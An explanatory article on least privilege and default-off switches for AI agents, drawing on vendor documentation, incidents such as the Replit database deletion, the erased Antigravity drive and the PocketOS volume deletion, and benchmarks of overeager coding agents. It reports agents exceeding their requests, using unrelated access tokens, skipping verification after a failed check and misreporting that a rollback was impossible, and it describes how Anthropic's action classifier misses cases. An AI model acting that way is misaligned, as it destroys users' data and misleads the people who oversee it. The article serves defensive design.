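# High-risk abilities switched off by default in AI agents: opt-in switches, allow-lists and warnings

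## Agents, their abilities and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, repeating until the task is complete or someone stops it. A chatbot returns text for a person to use as they choose, whereas an agent on a personal computer can run terminal commands, edit files, open links, or press keys and click in whatever window is in front. Each kind of action the software allows is an *ability*. The more abilities an agent has, the more damage a wrong choice by the model can do. For example, misreading an instruction can lead an agent to delete a folder, where a chatbot would only have given a bad answer.

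Makers of agents have several ways to limit that damage. They can ship the riskiest abilities *default-off*, so each stays unavailable until a person or an administrator enables it with an *opt-in switch*. They can write an *allow-list* of permitted commands or links and refuse everything else or send it for approval. They can show warnings while a risky ability is on. They can also run the agent in a *sandbox*, where the operating system limits the files and network a process can reach. Most of these controls act during the cycle that turns a request into an effect on the machine.

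### From request to action

A language model produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, the model outputs a structured request to use one of them (a *tool call*), and software outside the model runs the operation and returns the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software builds a prompt from instructions, a list of tools, a note of the current folder and the user's message, then sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model writes a closing message.

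Suppose a user starts an agent of this kind in the Downloads folder and types "clear out my old downloads". One of the tools on the list runs shell commands, the text commands a person types in a terminal. The model calls this tool to list the files with their dates, and the software runs the command and adds the listing to the conversation. Next the model proposes `find . -type f -mtime +90 -delete`, which deletes every file in the folder and its subfolders that was last modified more than ninety days ago. The user mentioned neither ninety days nor subfolders. Unless something blocks the command, the software deletes the files and the model reports that the folder is tidy.

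The earliest place to restrict an agent's abilities is the list of tools the model receives. Anthropic's permissions documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a deny rule that consists only of a tool's name, such as `Bash` for the shell tool, and removes that tool from the list. The model can still explain how to clear a folder, but it cannot clear one without the shell or another tool that deletes files. An ability can be switched off by default in the same way.

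Even if a tool is on the list, the software can refuse a particular call. For example, the deny rule `Bash(rm *)` blocks commands that begin with `rm`, the usual command for deletion, but leaves the shell available. The software enforces such rules whatever the model concludes, whereas writing "never delete anything" in the agent's instructions only influences what the model attempts. Deny rules take precedence over allow rules and, according to Anthropic's permissions guide for developers, apply even in the mode that skips approval prompts.

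A rule on `rm` would not catch the `find` command above, since the rule matches the text of the command. In the manual mode, however, Claude Code requires a person's approval for a `find` command that deletes files, even if the user has allowed `find` commands in general. The *approval prompt* shows the command and stops the agent until the user answers. The user can refuse and attach a note ("only the installers"), which the model receives as the reason for the refusal. A user who reads the command and knows what `-mtime` means might also notice the ninety days at this point.

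The last place is the operating system. Here the command starts, but its process can't change the files, for example because a sandbox lets it write only in another folder. This protection does not depend on how the model phrased the command. By contrast, in Anthropic's example, a rule against edits in a folder called `secrets` stops the agent's file tools and recognised shell commands, but a script that opens files itself can still write there. The University of Vermont, in its guidance on Claude Code, also distinguishes between rules that the program checks before a tool runs and a sandbox around the shell and the processes it starts. A sandbox may not cover every tool either. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

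### Whose rights the agent uses

Without a sandbox, the operating system would normally allow the deletion. Desktop systems mostly attach access rights to accounts, and a program that a user starts normally runs under that user's account, as do any commands the program starts. In their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder use *principal* for the entity that receives authorisations and is accountable for their use. By that definition the user and the agent are one principal, so the system treats the deletion as the owner deleting their own files.

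Giving an agent the user's own permissions is convenient because it needs no set-up and lets the agent do nearly anything the user might ask. It also gives the agent access that the user did not have in mind, including to documents in other folders and to any passwords or access tokens in files the user can read. An agent started under the administrator account would have the administrator's rights over the whole machine. As a precaution, Anthropic blocks Claude Code on Linux and macOS from starting under that account in the mode that skips permission prompts, unless the program detects that it is running in a sandbox.

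### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information, two of which apply directly here. *Least privilege* requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wrote that this mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, and compared it to the military rule of need-to-know. *Fail-safe defaults* means that designers should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The system denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which it grants access. They credited this principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

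They argue for fail-safe defaults because these make mistakes easier to notice. In a large system, the designers will give some objects too little thought. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission explicitly tends to block something that should be allowed, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that works by exclusion tends to let something through, which may never be noticed in normal use.

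The two principles are easy to confuse because a careful design follows both. Least privilege limits what a program is permitted to do, while fail-safe defaults determine what happens when nobody has decided whether to allow an action. Claude Code's developer kit illustrates the difference. A developer can pre-approve a single tool, `Read`, and separately choose a mode that determines how the software treats tools not on the list. In `dontAsk` mode, it denies nearly every other call that would have needed approval. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it approves shell commands and file edits despite the same one-item list, and Anthropic warns developers about this.

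Conversely, an agent can have a safe default and still violate the principle of least privilege. For example, it might keep all its risky abilities off until the user flips a single switch, which turns on the shell, the mouse and access to the whole disk. A user who flips that switch to tidy one folder grants the agent far more access than the job requires.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

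Restricting access limits damage whatever caused the action, but the cause affects how well a particular control works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from the first half of 2026, distinguishes four causes. In *overeager behaviour*, the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. For example, it might empty the trash after clearing the Downloads folder. In an *honest mistake*, the agent misjudges how far an action reaches. The `find` command above goes by the date of last modification, which may be last year for a contract that the user unpacked from an archive yesterday. In *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a downloaded text file, to redirect it. A *misaligned model* pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates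 every model for it before release.

*Model error* is harm without an attacker, caused by either overeager behaviour or honest mistakes. It is the main subject here, and prompt injection is discussed where a product or study deals with both. In one ordinary-looking case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

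Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action, but a block can protect well against an error and poorly against an attacker. An agent that errs is usually not trying to get past a rule, and it writes the command in a familiar form. Anthropic says that deny rules cover the form Claude usually produces and are not a security boundary around the program. An attacker can look for a form that the rule misses. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a check that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. An attacker can exploit the remaining 1%, which would be only an occasional failure if nobody were searching for it. Saltzer and Schroeder had already written that careful design can make an accidental bypass as improbable as one likes, but that one would be ill-advised to rely on such a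 mechanism against systematic attack.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action it reviews. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions planted there cannot reach it directly. This restriction also makes some actions harder to judge when there is no attacker. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job the user never named, the classifier does not have the information to determine whether the job's name came from a real query or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection.

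In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The gap between these rates is somewhat uncertain because 52 is a small sample and the artificial attempts only partly represent real attacks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. Overeager actions start from a real request, so they are harder to tell from authorised ones than password theft is.

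An agent does not always stop at an obstacle, even when no attacker is directing it. In another logged case, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips verification. When auto mode refuses an action, it therefore tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the model and refers the matter to the user.

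### Why agents hold more access than a task needs

Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents do not yet follow least privilege and typically have uniform access to all their tools, whether or not the current task needs them. Part of the reason is that an agent has no fixed program. An Android app does a known set of things, so its developer can choose permissions in advance and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. A language model can carry out any number of different programs, depending on what the user asks for. There is also no developer to write the access policy, only a user who may have no security expertise.

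In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have access to nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue, which calls for different permissions. Wiping the agent's context and working out a new policy is secure but throws away useful information. Keeping the context means working out the new policy with untrusted text already in it. The downloads request raises a simpler version of the problem. The minimum grant would cover deleting old files in one folder, but nobody has said what counts as old.

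Mouse and keyboard control is even harder to restrict. A policy for a file-deletion tool can name the files, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore consider it nonsensical to write policies for browser agents at the level of clicks and keystrokes. Research has progressed further on tools with clear definitions. Christodorescu and colleagues cite Progent, a language for writing rules about individual tool calls, which cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% in one evaluation. That result does not show how many model errors such rules would prevent.

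Least privilege applies to how long an agent holds a right as well as to what the right covers. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that an extra right needed for one action should end as soon as the action is complete. They consider fixed, hand-written policies inadequate because an agent's plan changes as it learns new facts. They propose creating an agent for each task, giving it only the data the task needs and discarding the agent afterwards.

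For now, the practical advice is to apply least privilege by hand. Christodorescu and colleagues quote OpenAI's documentation: "Enable only the connectors needed for the current task." An opt-in switch follows that advice only roughly, since it covers a whole kind of action and may stay on long after the task is over. But it doesn't depend on correctly predicting, from one vague sentence, everything the agent will need.

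## What makes an operation high-risk

The maker of an agent has to decide which abilities to put behind an opt-in switch. A *high-risk operation* is an action whose mistaken use can do wide, lasting or irreversible damage. To identify one, it helps to ask whether anyone can undo it, how far its effects reach, how many different things the ability behind it can do, and whether the user would notice a mistake in time.

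### Four tests

An operation is reversible only if the user can undo it in practice. Deleting a file in the Windows file manager normally sends it to the Recycle Bin, but deleting it with a terminal command does not. A user with a backup can still recover the file, but only as it was when the backup was made, and only if they know the backup exists.

Engineers often call the reach of an action its *blast radius*. A wrong edit to a shared database has a larger blast radius than a wrong edit to a draft on someone's laptop, because it affects everyone who relies on the data and not just the draft's author. Reach also includes whatever the action makes possible. Reading a file that contains a password changes nothing by itself, but it gives the agent a way into the account.

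An ability that can do more things is riskier because its mistakes are harder to foresee. A tool that renames photos can give a photo the wrong name, but a shell can start almost any program on the machine, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

Whether the user notices in time depends on how fast the damage happens and how visible it is. An agent can delete a database in seconds, before anyone has read the command. A wrong figure in an old spreadsheet does its harm slowly but may go unnoticed until the last good backup is gone. A two-day period for restoring deleted data therefore protects a business that uses the data every day, but does little for an archive that nobody opens until the next quarter.

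### Six operations compared

| Operation | Can someone undo it? | How far do its effects reach? | How many things can the ability do? | Would the user notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Nothing changes, but nobody can take back a disclosure | The file and anything its contents unlock | One | Rarely |
| Editing a file under version control | Yes, back to the last saved version | The project, until someone publishes it | One | Usually, when reviewing the changes |
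| Running a shell command | Depends on the command | Everything the user's account can reach | Almost anything | Often only afterwards |
| Sending raw input | Depends on what is on the screen | Every open program and signed-in account | Almost anything | Only while watching |
| Opening a link | Usually | The program that handles the link | Varies with the URL scheme | Usually, because a window opens |
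| Sending a message | Rarely | Everyone who receives it | One | Usually after delivery |

Reading is low-risk by most of the tests, and Anthropic lets Claude Code's auto mode read and search files without a review because these tools can't change anything. Reading secrets is the exception. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens. The searches changed nothing, but a token found this way might have belonged to a different task with much wider permissions.

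Anthropic's auto mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a review, since the user can inspect those edits afterwards through version control, software such as Git that keeps earlier versions of a project's files. But version control can restore only the versions the user has saved in it. If the user last saved a version in Git yesterday, and the agent overwrites a file they have worked on today, Git can't restore today's changes.

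Shell commands and raw input are the riskiest operations. They belong together because an agent that controls the keyboard can open a terminal and type commands. Opening a link to a web page is usually harmless and visible, but a link with a different URL scheme may start another program.

Sending a message is hard to classify because the ability does only one thing but its effect can't be undone. In another entry in Anthropic's log, an agent trying to share a script for debugging composed a command to post it on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing code. Auto mode treats this as a leak because the user may consider the script confidential. Deleting the post would not help if someone had already copied it.

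### Why a shell gets the rating of its worst command

A shell should be rated by the worst command it allows, even though most commands a coding agent runs are harmless, such as listing a folder or running a test. Permission to use the shell is also permission to erase the disk, and the person who grants it cannot know which commands the model will later choose. A designer can rate a narrower tool by what it does. If a tool can only list the open requests in a code project, the worst it can do is list the wrong ones.

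A vendor can allow specific uses of a general ability without allowing all of them. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules that keep Codex from treating every shell command as equally safe. One rule lets the agent view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without asking. Another allows three subcommands of `kubectl`, a program for managing groups of servers, that only inspect them, but it doesn't cover the whole program, which can also delete what it inspects.

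Anthropic makes a similar distinction when a user turns on auto mode. The software sets aside any rule that allows all shell commands or a whole script interpreter such as Python, and keeps narrow rules such as permission to run a code formatter. A short script run through an interpreter can do nearly anything a shell can. Many users had written the broad rules for convenience while they were approving other actions by hand. If those rules stayed active, the commands most able to cause damage would run without the classifier checking them. Anthropic admits that any list of such broad rules will be incomplete.

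### The Replit database, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs code from a user's descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and according to SaaStr he repeated this in eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands on the live database that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

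The agent could reach this data because the development version and the live app shared a database, which Lemkin had not realised. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. SaaStr wrote that Replit's design gave it no way to enforce a freeze.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. So the deletion was reversible, but a user who believed the agent's claim might not have tried to recover the data.

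Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, still carry over to the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

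### The drive that Antigravity erased, late 2025

Google launched Antigravity, a program for building software with agents, in November 2025. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who knew only a little programming and wanted an app to sort his photos into folders by the ratings he gave them. During troubleshooting, the app's server needed a restart. To allow this, Windows Central reports, he asked the agent to delete the server's cache of temporary files.

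The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports. The command deletes a folder and everything in it, in this case the whole D: drive. The `/q` option turns off the Windows confirmation prompt. Tassos was also using Turbo mode, in which Antigravity executes commands without waiting for the user, so he saw no approval prompt showing the path.

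He had asked for a deletion, and the agent made an honest mistake about the target. The command bypassed the Recycle Bin and he could not recover the files, although he had copies of most of them on another drive. He partly blamed himself for trusting the tool, but he also blamed its design for lacking guardrails against obviously dangerous commands.

Google told The Register only that it was investigating. Antigravity later gained a terminal sandbox, but documentation from that period, quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, shows that it was off by default and available only on macOS, so it would not have protected a Windows drive. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, version 2.1.1, from June 2026, made the agent ask for confirmation before touching certain sensitive folders, including `.cache`, when strict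 mode is on. The reply does not connect this change with the lost drive.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding program, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found that two sets of login details did not match. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, which nobody had asked to delete anything, tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

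The agent needed an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation on the account. With one request, the agent deleted the live database and its visible backups in nine seconds. A designer who rated the token by its purpose would have called it narrow, but under the rule for general abilities, it should be rated by the worst operation it allowed.

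Crane restored a backup that was three months old. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane therefore lost much less data than he feared when he wrote his post, but the recovery could not undo the disruption that weekend.

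Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that narrower kinds existed, but conceded that the token-creation process did not make clear which kind to pick. They agree about how deletion worked. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but a request sent directly by a program deleted them at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for both routes. The company also delayed the deletion of backups, because deletion had made them look unavailable even though copies survived elsewhere.

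When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is right, the case combines overeager behaviour with an honest mistake about what the deletion would affect. But an explanation that a model writes after the event may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about whether its own platform could restore a database.

### Anthropic's incident log

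Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes three cases that the company attributes to overeager behaviour. One agent deleted remote branches after a vague request to "clean up old branches", another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

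As in the public cases, the requests were ordinary, and the danger came from a target that was larger than the user meant or belonged to someone else. Deleting the branches on the user's own machine would have affected one person, but deleting them on the server affected everyone who shared the repository. Anthropic's article doesn't report what anyone lost or recovered, so the log is better evidence of how errors start than of how much damage they do. Anthropic responded with auto mode, and instructed its classifier not to treat a request to clean up branches as permission to delete them in bulk.

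### What incident reports leave out

These cases don't show how often agents fail, because nobody counts the times Antigravity cleared a cache correctly or a Replit user declared a freeze and nothing went wrong. Four or five striking accidents could come from an agent that fails once in a hundred tasks or once in ten million. They also can't show that one product is safer than another, because a more widely used product will have more accidents at the same error rate.

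The reports are also selective, because a person may post about losing a whole drive but never notice that an agent quietly changed a setting. Some remain unconfirmed, such as *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum in which a user describes losing an entire C: drive to Antigravity in July 2026. The cases do show that a particular kind of damage is possible under particular conditions. This helps in setting a default, because a designer needs to know, among other things, the worst an ability can do.

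### Benchmarks of harm without an attacker

A benchmark can supply the missing denominator by running agents many times on the same tasks, but few benchmarks test for harm on ordinary requests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, placed only one paper in this category. That paper, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested four coding agents on 500 harmless requests, each of which the agent could complete without overstepping.

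In one comparison, four agents were asked to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish and two belonged to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, looked outdated but held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents destroyed the password file but still completed the task, so they would have passed a test that measured only completion.

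Qu and colleagues wrote checks for each task in advance, such as whether `.env.old` still existed at the end, and called a run overeager if it triggered at least one check. They collected about 7,500 runs with the approval gate off. The table gives the share of overeager runs for the three models they tried in all four agents.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
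| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

With the same model, the rate ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the software around the model, particularly OpenHands' practice of asking before it continues. The figures don't estimate how often these agents cause harm in daily use, because the team kept only scenarios in which a scripted careless agent triggered more checks than a scripted cautious one. This excludes all work where there is nothing to damage. A human reviewer who looked at 50 runs found that the checks had missed no overeager runs, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

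The team also tested whether it helps to tell the agent what it may do. They prepared 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except for a paragraph stating the limits of the user's consent. In Claude Code, removing the paragraph raised the rate from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. The July survey quotes the GLM-4.6 result and suggests that the agent was matching a sentence about scope instead of working out the limits from the task. That may be so, but when Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the scenarios, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Stating the limits probably reduces the risk, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the task.

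In *SNARE*, much the same team (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later built a benchmark that searches for failures. They ran each of the 20 pairings of four agents and five models 500 times. After each batch, the software directed more runs towards the scenario types that had most often led to overeager behaviour, while keeping a minimum number for every type. It also added one or two small nudges to the request or the files. Of the 10,000 runs, 19.51% were overeager, with rates ranging from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

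In one *SNARE* task, the agent had to move an old database to a new structure. All four agent-and-model pairs in the paper's illustration opened a file of live passwords and copied the passwords into files they were writing, when they could have used a variable's name instead. Reading the file caused the harm, and a user who checked only whether the database had moved would have missed it.

OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first benchmark and the highest single rate in the second. The benchmarks tested different models, and *SNARE* also counts files that the agent adds or deletes without being asked, so the figures are not directly comparable. The reversal is still a good reason not to give an agent more access just because it did well on one test. In both studies, the choice of agent software mattered more than the choice of model. Qu and colleagues attribute 56% of the variation in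 *SNARE* to the software, 21% to the model, and the rest to particular combinations of the two.

These figures concern coding agents. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop by simulated mouse and keyboard. Each instruction is harmless, and the harm becomes apparent only while the agent carries it out, so a check of the user's request alone would miss it. In an example from the paper, Claude 4.5 Sonnet went ahead with such a task.

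### Does the risk lie in the context?

The same command can delete a rubbish file or the only copy of a password. One could therefore argue that it makes little sense to call an ability high-risk, because the risk depends on what the agent does with it and where. Qu and colleagues, who designed a benchmark, partly agree. They sorted 55 kinds of action by whether each needs explicit permission, and one of their three answers is "only when destructive". Their scheme requires permission to send changes to a project's main version, but not to send the same changes to a separate branch.

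*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should decide whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it, considering whose authority the agent is using, for which task and on what target. A broad permission granted at the start cannot take these facts into account. Under such a scheme, the PocketOS token would have worked for changing a domain but not for deleting a volume.

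The objection is right about individual actions, but the vendor has to choose a default before the agent takes any. At that point it doesn't know whether the folder will hold holiday photos or payroll records, whether a backup exists or whether the user can read a terminal command. Google, for example, advertised Antigravity to hobbyists as well as professional developers. For an ability as general as the shell, the vendor has to assume that some users will have sensitive files, no backup and no way to tell what a command does. Once a user has enabled the shell, the software can still check each command in context.

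Judging the context also went wrong in several of the cases. By its own account, the PocketOS agent thought it was deleting something in staging. Abdelwahab observes that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the software treats them alike, and that an agent often does not. A separate checker can help, but it can also misread the situation, as Anthropic's classifier sometimes did with the user's consent. If the ability is switched off, neither the agent nor a checker has to judge the context.

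If a vendor rated every ability by its worst case, little would remain on, because even reading a file can expose a password. A more workable rule is to apply that standard strictly to abilities that can do almost anything and to examine narrow ones more closely. A vendor can also lower the risk of an operation by changing the system around it. The request that deleted the PocketOS volume would still go through under Railway's new rules, but the owner would have 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

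## Abilities that stay off until someone turns them on

Vendors that keep high-risk abilities off by default differ in who can turn them on, how many are turned on at once, and for how long. In one product, any user might turn on a single tool for an afternoon, while in another an administrator might turn on a whole group of abilities for everyone and never look at the setting again.

### Five properties of a switch

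Opt-in switches can differ in who may turn them on, what they cover, whom they apply to, how long they stay on, and whether the ability is visible to the model while it is off.

A vendor can let any user turn on a high-risk ability or reserve the switch for administrators. Reserving it makes sense in an office, where the user may be in a hurry and someone else is responsible for the computer. On a home computer, the only user is usually also the administrator, so the restriction changes little.

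A switch that only lets an agent send email is easy to judge, but one labelled "agent features" may cover several abilities, and a user who needs one of them has to accept the rest. A switch can also apply to one conversation, one agent, one user account or the whole device. If it affects people other than the one who turned it on, they take on a risk they did not choose.

Most settings stay as they are until someone changes them, but a switch could turn itself off when the task ends or after an hour. This matters because people turn an ability on when they need it for a job, then have little reason to remember to turn it off.

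While the ability is off, the software can hide the tool from the model or refuse each call to it. Hiding the tool works only if the software also rejects calls to hidden tools, since a model can output the name of a tool it was never shown. If the software refuses calls instead, the agent knows the ability exists and can tell the user which switch would let it finish the task. But the agent may treat the refusal as an ordinary failure, and agents often respond to failures by trying a more powerful tool.

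### Windows 11's experimental agentic features

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced a version of Copilot Actions that works on local files in Windows 11. Copilot Actions is an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through a person's apps. It runs only if someone has turned on "Experimental agentic features", a setting that is off by default. According to Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn the setting on, and it then applies to every user of the device. The setting lets Windows create separate accounts for agents and a workspace where they run, and it lets agents request access to the user's files.

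Windows gives the agent its own standard account, which can have different permissions from the user's and makes the agent's actions distinguishable from the user's. Windows creates this account only once someone enables the workspace, so while the setting is off, the agent has no account of this kind to run under. This is a stronger restriction than refusing a call.

The *agent workspace* is a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where the agent works while the user does other things. The agent sees only a limited part of what the user is doing, but it can use any app installed for all users of the machine. To keep an app away from agents, someone has to install it only for particular users.

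Originally, if an agent needed files from the user's profile, the setting let Windows give it read and write access to six folders at once: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. A user who objected had to turn off the whole setting. An agent asked to tidy Downloads could also change tax records in Documents. The agent's separate account limited its access to the rest of the profile, but many people keep nearly all their important files in those six folders.

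In preview builds from 26100.7344 onwards (around December 2025), Windows asks for the user's consent before an agent can access the folders. On each agent's settings page, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. The choice still covers all six folders together, so a user cannot allow Downloads and refuse Documents. In these builds, Windows also asks before an agent runs an *agent connector*, a bridge to an app or a system tool.

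None of this checks what the agent does inside a folder it is allowed to use, so the `find` command from the earlier example could still delete the contract in Downloads.

Microsoft writes on the same page that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The per-agent choice makes them more granular, but the page lists no time limit for the main setting or for the option to always allow access, so both presumably last until someone changes them.

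SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reported Microsoft's warning that only people who understand the security implications should enable the setting. An administrator can follow this advice, but enabling the setting turns the feature on for everyone who uses the device, whether or not they understand it. Those users have some say later, when they are asked for consent.

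Microsoft promised in October 2025 to add more granular controls before general release. The support page still described the setting as a preview in June 2026, so its defaults could change again.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes abilities that stay on unless the user turns on a restriction called Lockdown Mode. This mode limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off features such as Agent Mode and live connections to other apps. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

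| Property | Windows agentic features | ChatGPT Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody touches the switch? | The abilities stay off | The abilities stay on |
| Who may use the switch? | An administrator | The user of a personal account, or an administrator in an organisation |
| What does it cover? | Agent accounts, the workspace and requests for six folders | Live web access, Agent Mode, Deep Research, live connectors, file downloads and a few other features |
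| For whom? | Every user of the device | One personal account, or the people to whom an administrator gives a special role |
| For how long? | No stated time limit | No stated time limit |
| How does "off" work? | Windows creates no agent account | Some features stop entirely, while browsing continues on stored pages |

Lockdown Mode is meant to stop attackers from using prompt injection to steal a user's data. It disables the connections that could carry the data out, so it does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. It also turns off Agent Mode, which reduces what a mistaken agent can do, but OpenAI does not present it as a protection against model error.

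Lockdown Mode is off by default, so a user who has never thought about the matter has the risky abilities anyway. This conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. OpenAI's defence is that most users do not need the mode, which it designed for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Many ordinary chatbot users also want live web access. If it were off by default, most of them would turn it on, so the switch would protect few people and the rest would learn to flip it without reading the warning.

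That defence is weaker for the other abilities in the bundle. Far fewer people need Agent Mode than web search, so OpenAI could have put the two behind different switches. Administrators have finer control and can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available under Lockdown Mode.

A protective switch also helps only if the people who need it find it. A large company's security team will probably read the announcement, but a self-employed accountant who has connected a client folder to ChatGPT may have just as much to lose and never open the security settings.

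### The argument for default-off

The usual argument for shipping a risky ability switched off has three premises: most users keep the default settings, most users do not need the ability, and an ability nobody uses can do no harm. If all three are true, the default protects most people without inconveniencing them, and the few who need the ability lose only the time it takes to turn it on.

There is good evidence that people keep defaults. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that run automatically when something happens in a code project. The study found that 99.8% had more access than they needed. At the time, GitHub normally gave workflows permission to write unless someone reduced it, and hardly anyone did. So people keep permissive defaults as well as restrictive ones, and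 the vendor's choice matters in both cases.

But people do change a default that keeps them from doing their work. Someone who installs a coding agent to run tests will soon turn on the shell. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that once people are working with an agent, they usually grant its requests for more access, though they weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. The first premise is therefore most reliable for abilities that few people need.

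Few people need an agent to control their screen, which Claude and Codex also keep behind a switch, but nearly everyone who uses a coding agent needs it to run commands. Parkinson and colleagues cite a Microsoft analysis which found that accounts and programs in cloud computing used only 1% of the permissions they held. Some of the other 99% may still have been necessary, since a permission to restore backups can go unused for a year and then become essential.

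A more serious problem with the second premise is that it is about users, whereas the need for an ability depends on the task. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The agent has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open issues, but its next task, fixing a broken build, requires it to write code. Someone who does both kinds of work needs the ability to write, so they turn it on, and it stays on while the agent summarises issues.

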